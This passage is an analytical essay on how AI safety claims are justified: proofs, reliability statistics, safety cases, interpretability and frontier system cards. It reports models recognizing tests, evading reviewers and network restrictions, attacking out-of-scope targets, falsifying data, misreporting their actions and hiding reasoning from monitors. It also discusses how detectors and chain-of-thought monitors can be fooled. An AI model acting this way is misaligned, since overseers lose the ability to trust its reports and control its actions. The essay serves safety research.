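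Its first focus is cybersecurity, and it will end in late 2027. ARIA invites further proposals in quarterly cycles, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026.

This brings the programme closer to what Dickson thought formal verification could realistically offer, which was better assurance that code has no internal flaws. The change doesn't prove him right about the rest, since faster progress in AI was one of ARIA's main reasons for it, and ARIA still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. Verified software could also prevent a lot of harm by leaving hostile people or AI systems fewer flaws to exploit, but protecting other systems from a dangerous AI model doesn't show that the model is safe. Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes verified software but rejects it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

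### Writing down the harm

As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the property it proves is the wrong one.

For some harms, the specification is fairly easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is precise, but it won't include new pathogens.

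"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that a model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require reading the model's beliefs from its activations. This is one of the few places where mechanistic interpretability could help with the specification itself, though nobody can yet read a model's beliefs reliably enough for a proof.

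Another option is a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies the harm. Once a system optimizes for a proxy, however, the proxy may stop tracking the harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a theorem guarantees that a chatbot never names any of 500 dangerous chemicals, a chatbot under pressure to be helpful might still describe how to make one without naming it, and the theorem would remain true. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a system that is good at planning may have to be very accurate.

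If we learn the specification from human choices, even unlimited data may fit several accounts of what people want. For example, someone who always takes the shortest route to work may be trying to save time or fuel, and we can't tell which from their choices until a longer but faster route opens.

Sometimes it helps to specify the behavior of the whole system rather than of each part. Engineers can define a collision without a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody has, so a proof about a self-driving car can have a precise goal even though its vision network doesn't. This works because physical position is a good measure of the harm, but there is no obvious equivalent for manipulation or for help with a weapon.

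### Learned catastrophe detectors

ARC's researchers have considered training one neural network to detect catastrophes and another to generate realistic inputs from random numbers. This would allow an exact statement of the safety property without defining harm by hand. How often the model sets off the detector on generated inputs would be a purely mathematical question about three networks. Researchers could try to estimate that rate with a mechanistic estimator, even if it were one in a billion.

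An answer to this question is only part of a limit on actual harm:

P_use(harm) ≤ P_gen(alarm) + P_gen(harm without alarm) + δ

P_use is a probability in actual use, P_gen is a probability on generated inputs, and δ is the largest amount by which any event's probability in use can exceed its probability on generated inputs. The estimator provides only the first term on the right.

Suppose it puts that term at one in a billion. To limit the second term, people could check generated cases for harm that the detector missed. By the 3/n rule, three million cases without a miss support a limit of one in a million, so the total limit would be about a thousand times weaker than the estimate suggests. This also assumes that people recognize every catastrophe they see. False alarms are less of a problem because they only make the limit more cautious.

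Nobody has a good way to measure δ for rare inputs. A generator trained on last year's prompts may never produce a jailbreak that someone invents next year. One could make the generator produce a wider range of inputs than people use, but an attacker needs only one input outside that range.

ARC's researchers also objected that the generator learns from real data, so an explanation of how the model behaves on generated inputs may also have to explain why the generator produces them. That would bring back facts about the world that cannot be derived by analyzing weights. Someone replied that if explanations add only a little to the compute needed for training, explaining the generator as well should be feasible. This addresses the worry about compute but leaves the problem of underivable facts. One of ARC's researchers described explaining behavior on generated inputs as the only application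 they had come up with that avoids such facts, and said they did not find it especially compelling.

A detector is also less reliable if a developer trains the model to set it off less often, because the model might learn to cause harm that the detector doesn't recognize. The estimated alarm rate could then be perfectly accurate while the actual risk grows. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer describes a similar difficulty in distinguishing an AI system that makes the world better from one that persuades its user that the world is better. He treats this as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve, and calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

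## Whether informal arguments can ever be enough

Even with a flawless proof about a model's weights, people still have to judge whether the theorem captures the harm and whether its assumptions hold, so every safety argument for a deployed system is partly informal. Researchers disagree about what the central claim, that the model won't do the harmful thing, requires. Some think it needs a proof before anyone deploys a dangerous system, while others think that enough imperfect evidence can support it.

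### The argument that only proof will do

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them. They argue that, because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI system may find and a malicious one will use.

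This is right about properties that have no proof, but in practice people usually face properties for which nobody has found one. For a language model, the only proof might be to run it on every possible input, so the model could be safe without anyone being able to show it.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without a proof, but they point out that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. The risk of manipulation is the stronger part of their case because, as Gross also argued, even a powerful AI system can't fake a valid proof. Proofs are also simple to check. The checker for MetaMath, a large library of formal proofs, takes 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write code and proofs but never the checker.

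Similarly, a model trained until a deception detector stops raising alarms may only have learned to evade it, as with ARC's catastrophe detector. A proved bound doesn't have this weakness. The Max-of-K bounds hold for any weights, so a developer could train a network to raise its bound, and every increase would be an increase in guaranteed accuracy.

Informal arguments also protect less against a system that looks for gaps than against accidents. Suppose reviewers have blocked 999 of 1,000 equally likely ways around a safeguard. That removes nearly all the risk of an accident, but little of the risk from a system that tries all 1,000.

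Tegmark and Omohundro consider the workings of neural networks far too messy to verify. They want neural networks to discover algorithms, which AI tools would then turn into ordinary code with a proof attached. If they are right, developers should replace powerful neural networks with this code before deployment, and better proofs about the networks themselves would matter little.

### What proofs leave to judgment

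*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He says a proof about a real machine depends on current physics and might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a mistaken proof gives no information about how often the system fails. Like Fetzer, they add that a proof concerns only a formal description of the product. Structural engineers allow for errors in their descriptions by making a bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent.

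Doubt about a proof's assumptions also limits the confidence it can provide:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure, if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions are false)

Even trust in a proof rests partly on informal evidence. If a proof limits the probability of failure to one in a billion, but people are only 99% sure of its assumptions, the overall limit is about 1%. This is pessimistic, since a false assumption doesn't always lead to a failure. Still, lowering the limit would take better evidence for the assumptions, not a better proof from the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

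Cryptography shows that people can sometimes rely on an unproved claim even against determined attackers. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the unproved claim that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly. The main evidence for this claim is that skilled people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. But factoring is a short, public and exact problem, while "this model will never deceive its users" is a much vaguer claim that nobody has had decades to attack.

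### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

A long record without failures is a poor substitute for a proof when failures must be extremely rare. Critical systems in civil aircraft, for example, are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

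Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance that it will run for another million is 0.1%. Testers would need to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before the program had a 50% chance of running for another billion. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing, but then most of their confidence would come from that reason.

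Butler and Finelli of NASA reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even a test that ends at the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, often faster than in normal use. This speeds up testing, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that as simulated testing gets easier, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the test detects failures correctly. Both are serious problems for language models, because a model may detect that it is being tested, and the grader is often another model.

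Fixing faults as testing reveals them gives diminishing returns, because common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

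A developer's good record adds only a little confidence. If all n products made with a method have been safe, and people had no prior view of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Even this assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an AI model much more capable than its predecessors.

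### Safety cases

Engineers regularly deploy systems that they can't test or prove to the required level. One way to justify this is a safety case, which starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. It also states the assumptions and explains why the smaller claims together support the main one. A regulator can challenge any step. The alternative is to require a list of good practices, often with little evidence that they work. The UK Ministry of Defence simplified its software standards by asking contractors for a safety case.

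Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds, and its main claim is that the agent can't cost it more than $100,000 a month in wrongful refunds. The payment system refuses any refund above $200 and allows at most 500 refunds a month. If these limits work and the agent can't change them, the claim follows by multiplication, and nobody needs to understand how the agent works. The payment code is ordinary software, so the shop could even prove that it enforces the limits.

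The company might also claim that the agent treats customers fairly. It could support this with tests and a partial account of the agent's internals, since managers can correct an unfair decision later. A safety case can therefore include both proofs and informal evidence, but including them doesn't make either one adequate.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that people usually combine different kinds of evidence informally, and often unconvincingly. When the two researchers mathematically combined a good development record with a long failure-free test, confidence rose, but not dramatically. Presenting weak evidence as a safety case makes its weaknesses easier to find but does not remove them.

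### Standards that match rigor to stakes

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. The lowest requires basic functional testing, the fourth requires a methodical design and review, and the seventh requires formal verification of the design. Evaluators must also consider more capable attackers at the higher levels. A high level means strong evidence for the security claims about the product, but those claims may be narrow.

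The avionics standard DO-178C sets its levels by the worst effect of a software failure. They determine, among other things, how much of the code the tests have to exercise:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition that can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
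| D | Minor | No minimum |
| E | None | No requirements |

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs, though they still need to run some tests on the real hardware. It doesn't require proofs, even at level A, which covers software whose failure could kill everyone on board. Aviation regulators therefore accept such software without a proof that it is correct. This is probably the best precedent for the view that informal arguments can be enough.

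Avionics standard-setters didn't think they had solved the problem. An earlier version of their standards set no numerical limit on software error rates because they trusted no method of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini say bluntly that the industry requires a very low failure rate, can't show that it has achieved it, and so uses "some other, insufficient method of certification". According to *Design for Validation*, a senior British aviation official admitted that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified anyway.

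Other industries have similar difficulties. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest level, but also states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. British nuclear guidelines were more cautious and told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate equipment.

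The precedent from aircraft software is also weaker when applied to neural networks. Aviation engineers can trace each part of a program to a written requirement, but nobody writes a requirement for each weight. Meeting the coverage rules would also mean little, because a single input runs nearly all the code of an ordinary transformer.

### Interpretability as one layer of defense

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, rejects his earlier view that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He had held that view because a deceptive AI system can say whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda was responding partly to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, which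 suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Nanda calls the argument an isolated demand for rigor because it emphasizes the flaws of behavioral tests but overlooks equally basic ones in interpretability, such as the errors its best tools leave and the difficulty of showing that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. He doubts that any current method will give high reliability (perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) for AI far smarter than people. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

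A commenter suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where deception might hide. Another replied that existing explanations cover about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Even a seemingly understood part could carry hidden information, for instance in the exact values of its activations.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defense, alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning and giving it tempting chances to misbehave. He considers this especially useful for AI systems that are powerful but not yet far more capable than people. A check that sometimes catches deception makes deception riskier for the model, even if nobody can rely on that check alone.

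Google DeepMind's team made a related argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims for complete explanations of networks and instead measures progress on practical tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

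This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, because it exposed a false result that more tests of the same kind would have repeated. But the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. Researchers also have to check that such an intervention reveals existing behavior rather than causing it. The result was enough to reject the original claim of 0% but not to establish that the rate was low.

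DeepMind's team warns that its own tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly decides to lie may do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging research by performance on such tasks favors work that improves scores over work that produces understanding. This may matter little when a tool finds problems, because people can confirm each one separately, but it matters more when a company cites the fact that a tool found no problems as evidence of safety.

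### Three checks that each miss one fault in ten

The strength of an argument built from several checks depends on whether the checks miss the same faults. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of the faults (0.1³) get past all three. If they always miss the same faults, 10% get past, and two of the checks add nothing.

Software engineers once hoped for independence of this kind. They had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system would fail only if at least two were wrong at once. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second. They calculate that the system's failure rate would be about one in 100 million per hour if the versions failed independently, but could be as high as 1% per hour if they did not.

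Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions brings some improvement over a single one, but that engineers can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates to get the combined rate.

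Some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that work separately tend to fail on the same ones. The same could happen with checks on an AI model. Suppose a fifth of all faults are hard to find, and each of three checks independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each check misses 10% of all faults, but all three miss 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%. That is 25 times the 0.1% we would expect if their misses were independent across all faults.

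The failures of three checks on one model's internals are probably closer to fully correlated than to independent. A deception probe, a set of transcoder features and an attribution graph all depend on the same activations, and researchers usually develop them on similar text. The graph is also built from the transcoder's features, so it can miss what the transcoder misses. If a dangerous mechanism activates only after a rare trigger that is missing from that text, all three are likely to miss it. A model under pressure to hide something may also make it harder for every method to find.

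Researchers could measure how dependent the checks are by planting known faults in models and counting how often several checks miss the same one. But Butler and Finelli warn that experiments can show dependence only when shared failures are fairly common. Even 100 years without a shared failure would not rule out a shared failure rate high enough to invalidate the calculation.

It is better to combine checks that can fail for different reasons, such as a probe, a behavioral test and a limit on what the model can access. But different methods can still fail together. For example, if the harm becomes too subtle for people to recognize even when someone points it out, human review and any detector trained on human judgments both become unreliable.

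In one special case, multiplication is justified. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider two safeguards, either of which can make a system safe. Safeguard A is complex and only fairly reliable. B is so simple and so thoroughly analyzed that it may be perfect. Then, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, summarize the result,

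P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

The system never fails if B is perfect, and the formula makes the worst-case assumption that a flawed B fails whenever A does. If A has a failure rate of one in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B has a flaw, the system's failure rate is at most one in a million, but someone still has to justify both of those numbers.

In an AI system, A might be a monitor that reads the model's activations and B a short program that blocks certain actions. B is a good candidate for a formal proof because it can be ordinary code. However, if an attacker knows which inputs defeat A, A's average failure rate no longer matters, and the limit returns to 1%.

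### How much rigor a use requires

Some uses need far less rigor than others. Let H be the harm from one failure, N the number of uses before people would notice a problem and fix it, and L the expected harm they will tolerate over that period. The failure rate p then has to satisfy

p ≤ L / (N × H)

Suppose a bad document summary costs a company $10. Staff review the system every 10,000 summaries, and the company will accept $1,000 of losses between reviews. The failure rate p can then be as high as 1%. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure are enough if they resemble real use, so asking for a circuit, let alone a proof, would waste money.

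Now suppose an agent controls equipment at a chemical plant, a failure costs $10 billion, and the operator will accept an expected loss of $100,000 over a million uses. The limit on p is then one in 100 billion, so testing alone would take 300 billion runs without a failure. Lowering H with a separate shutdown system that the agent can't control is probably easier than finding a proof or a mechanistic estimate.

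Reversibility affects both H and N. If people can easily undo a failure, they can start with a small release and learn from mistakes. If the first failure is permanent, such as the release of a weapon recipe, the early uses can't serve as a safe trial, and N has to include every use while the system is available. A failure can also prevent people from correcting later ones, for example if a model copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

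The formula assumes that failures occur at some average rate. If someone chooses inputs to cause a failure, p has to be low enough on the worst input that person can find. An average from testing, resampling or a mechanistic estimate doesn't establish this. The same problem arises if the model behaves well until it detects that a harmful action would succeed. In both cases, a developer needs a claim about every input the model could receive, or a limit on the damage that holds whatever the model does.

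Informal arguments can therefore be enough when failures do little harm, can be reversed and are not deliberately sought, and when reliable outside limits keep them that way. For a frontier model that could cause permanent, large-scale harm at the request of a determined user, informal evidence can't show that failures would be rare enough, and nobody has a proof that could replace it. A developer can restrict the model's access or its users, or not deploy it. Anyone who deploys it anyway accepts a risk of unknown size. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that society should openly debate such a decision as a question of acceptable risk, and that nobody should stretch the technical evidence to make the decision look settled.

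## The evidence that deployment decisions have rested on

Companies released many frontier models in 2025 and 2026, although nobody can yet show that catastrophic failures of such a model would be rare enough. Developers explain their release decisions mainly in system cards, which they publish with new models to report their tests and the risks they found. Some of Anthropic's cards include evidence from inside the model, but Anthropic and OpenAI justify releases mostly by citing the model's behavior and comparisons with earlier models.

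### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

About 25 pages of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, cover "white-box" investigations, which use a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. One of the methods, logit diff amplification, makes rare behavior easier to find. It compares the scores that an earlier and a later version of the model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the change:

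amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

In an invented case with two possible outputs, training raises the probability of the harmful one from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 22,000. Testers who drew a thousand samples would probably miss it. With α = 2, the harmful output appears in about 12% of samples, so they would soon notice it. But the method only finds changes made by training, so it would miss a harmful behavior that the model had both before and after.

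Anthropic also looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes features that became active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The features seemed to represent something artificial about the scenario. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The misalignment rate rose from zero to about 8%.

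The evidence is at the second level, intervention, because the researchers changed the activations and measured the effect on behavior. It supports a claim about a few features but doesn't establish limits on what the rest of the network might do. Researchers testing a complete explanation would try to establish those limits.

According to Transformer, the model was still at least as aligned as previous Claude models when the features were suppressed. The internal evidence therefore cast doubt on the perfect test scores but not on the comparison with earlier models. A much worse result might have changed Anthropic's decision, but it is unclear how bad it would have had to be.

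### Anthropic's cards in 2026

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and researchers used gradients to identify which ones mattered. Gradients measure the effect of slight changes, so they can be a poor guide to what happens when a feature is removed entirely. On their own, such results fall between the first and second levels.

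In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reports interpretability analyses indicating that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behavioral tests alone would have trouble distinguishing this from carelessness. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that doesn't notice a rule, but one that knowingly breaks it needs different training.

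Anthropic released the model despite the finding, having judged its alignment risk to be "very low". The executive summary originally had "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected on June 25 to match the detailed assessment. The correction is hard to interpret because readers can't tell what probability separates a low risk from a very low one. An argument of the form "the failure rate is at most p" would have to include a value for p.

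Later verdicts depended heavily on earlier ones. The alignment verdict in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, was based on Fable 5's already very low risk and on Opus 5 being no more capable overall and showing "no new concerning alignment properties". Evidence about Fable 5's internals could support the verdict on Opus 5 only if the two models work in similar ways.

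Comparisons like this can also hide a slow increase in risk. If the tests can't detect a 20% rise from one model to the next, ten releases in a row could each look no worse than the last while the risk grew sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Anthropic does report some increases. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's assessment that the risk from that model is very low, "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Mowshowitz thinks the risk will probably keep rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques.

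The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness but considers some of its verdicts overconfident. One reason is that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so they might agree because they share its assumptions. Another is that monitors of a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. Evidence from activations could help detect this unwritten reasoning, but researchers would first have to show that they can read the relevant reasoning there.

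### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven main claims about the launch and cites no evidence from the model's internals for any of them.

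The case for the model's alignment rests on tests of behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in situations such as these:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted server outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
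| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misalignment in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built some of these tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't simply have learned to pass them, which makes the improvement more convincing. The last row comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on OpenAI employees' past work. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73.

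OpenAI's monitor judged these cases partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could be due to the monitor missing more misbehavior. This would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught about half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehavior as of Sol's. That seems unlikely, because many of the flagged actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, are visible without the chain of thought.

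The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, this rules out a rate above about 1 in 18,000 if the simulation resembles real use and the monitor recognizes every such plan. Even at a lower rate, a model with millions of users could fail many times.

Outside evaluators also found problems that OpenAI's tests had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave better in reality.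 Even so, the gap between 12% on this test and 0% on OpenAI's planted-server test shows that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, was even more cautious. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

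OpenAI still decided that Astra was safe enough to deploy because, it said, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. On September 9, it added to the card that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Both statements are reasonable, but the comparison with Sol supports only the claim that replacing Sol with Astra reduces certain kinds of misbehavior. Astra is also more capable, so its failures could do more harm even if they are rarer.

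### Written reasoning and activations

A chain of thought is text that a model produces, and it may leave out the computation that matters, even though it can look like evidence from inside the model. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. In a broader test of such instructions, with chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

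OpenAI relies on chains of thought to detect misalignment. Tomek Korbak, one of its alignment researchers, wrote that this monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalizes. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI didn't specify the limit. The card lists activation-based methods among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating.

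OpenAI already used activations for the more modest purpose of flagging suspicious activity. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described classifiers that check the activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that by October, OpenAI was also sending a random 5% of cleared activity for further review. This sampling checks the classifiers without requiring anyone to understand the model. However, a type of failure that the classifiers always miss would have to occur about 59 times before the sample had a 95% chance of including one.

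A classifier of this kind can be useful even if nobody knows why its signal accompanies misbehavior. It provides evidence about the actions it examines, and its accuracy has to be measured on examples. It doesn't explain the model's behavior, so it hardly fits even the first of the four levels.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had regressed in two areas compared with GPT-6 Astra. According to the explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026),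 in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also attributes the decision to internal tests of behavior.

Behavioral evidence is a much better reason to stop a release than to allow one. A few clear cases of deception were enough to show that the model was unsuitable, whatever the mechanism behind them.

OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. If one of them passes the tests that Astra failed, the result will be ambiguous, because more training could have removed the deception or only made it harder to detect. Internal evidence would help most in this case. Researchers could look for a mechanism behind the deception in the rejected model and check whether its successor still has it.

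Other pauses in 2026 had similar causes. In July, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees' use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). In August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller training runs and from tests of behavior and safeguards. The run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

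### OpenAI's safety cases

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases about reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars:

- **Alignment training:** developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, and block models that recognize tests too often.
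- **Containment:** they should have models attack the sandboxes and other systems around the training run to find weaknesses before a model in training does.
- **Monitoring:** they should watch actions live, pause a run automatically when they detect serious misbehavior, and keep records that nobody can alter.

None of these recommendations involves explaining how the model works. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

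By November, OpenAI had extended the approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also requires stronger "evidence of aligned behavior" during training, which could include evidence from the model's internals but doesn't have to.

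Much of this argument is about systems around the model, which engineers can test more directly. For example, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company built this control after an agent in training got past its network restrictions on September 20. The incident also led the company to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A fast shutdown limits the harm from a failure only if someone notices the failure in time, and in August OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes.

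### Practice and the four levels

The internal evidence in these decisions reached the second level at best. Mechanistic estimates and proofs weren't feasible, because researchers have produced useful ones only for networks far smaller than Sonnet 4.5 or Astra.

Even at the second level, developers could do more with existing methods. They could state a full explanation of why a model refuses a dangerous request, resample everything the explanation treats as irrelevant, and report how often the model still refuses. The earlier case studies suggest that the first attempts would score badly, but even a bad score would be useful to know before a release.

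In their published reasons, developers also say little about how much weight they gave the internal evidence. They could remedy this by announcing in advance which internal findings would delay a release.

### What the companies' frameworks require

A developer's safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. Models with Critical capability also need such safeguards during development. The standard concerns how much risk remains, so OpenAI could try to meet it with tests, monitors or restrictions on access, with or without an explanation of how the model works.

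Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to describing an argument. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, it called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Interpretability could contribute to such a case, but the policy didn't specify the type of evidence or level of rigor required. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in the same comparison, specifies which of the company's councils must approve a response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

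*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by the evaluation group METR in August 2024, compares the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had at the time. It describes evaluations that try to draw out a model's full capabilities, conditions for halting development or deployment, and an interest in outside oversight. These policies mainly cover what a model can do and when to check, with much less on how to show that a capable model won't misuse its abilities.

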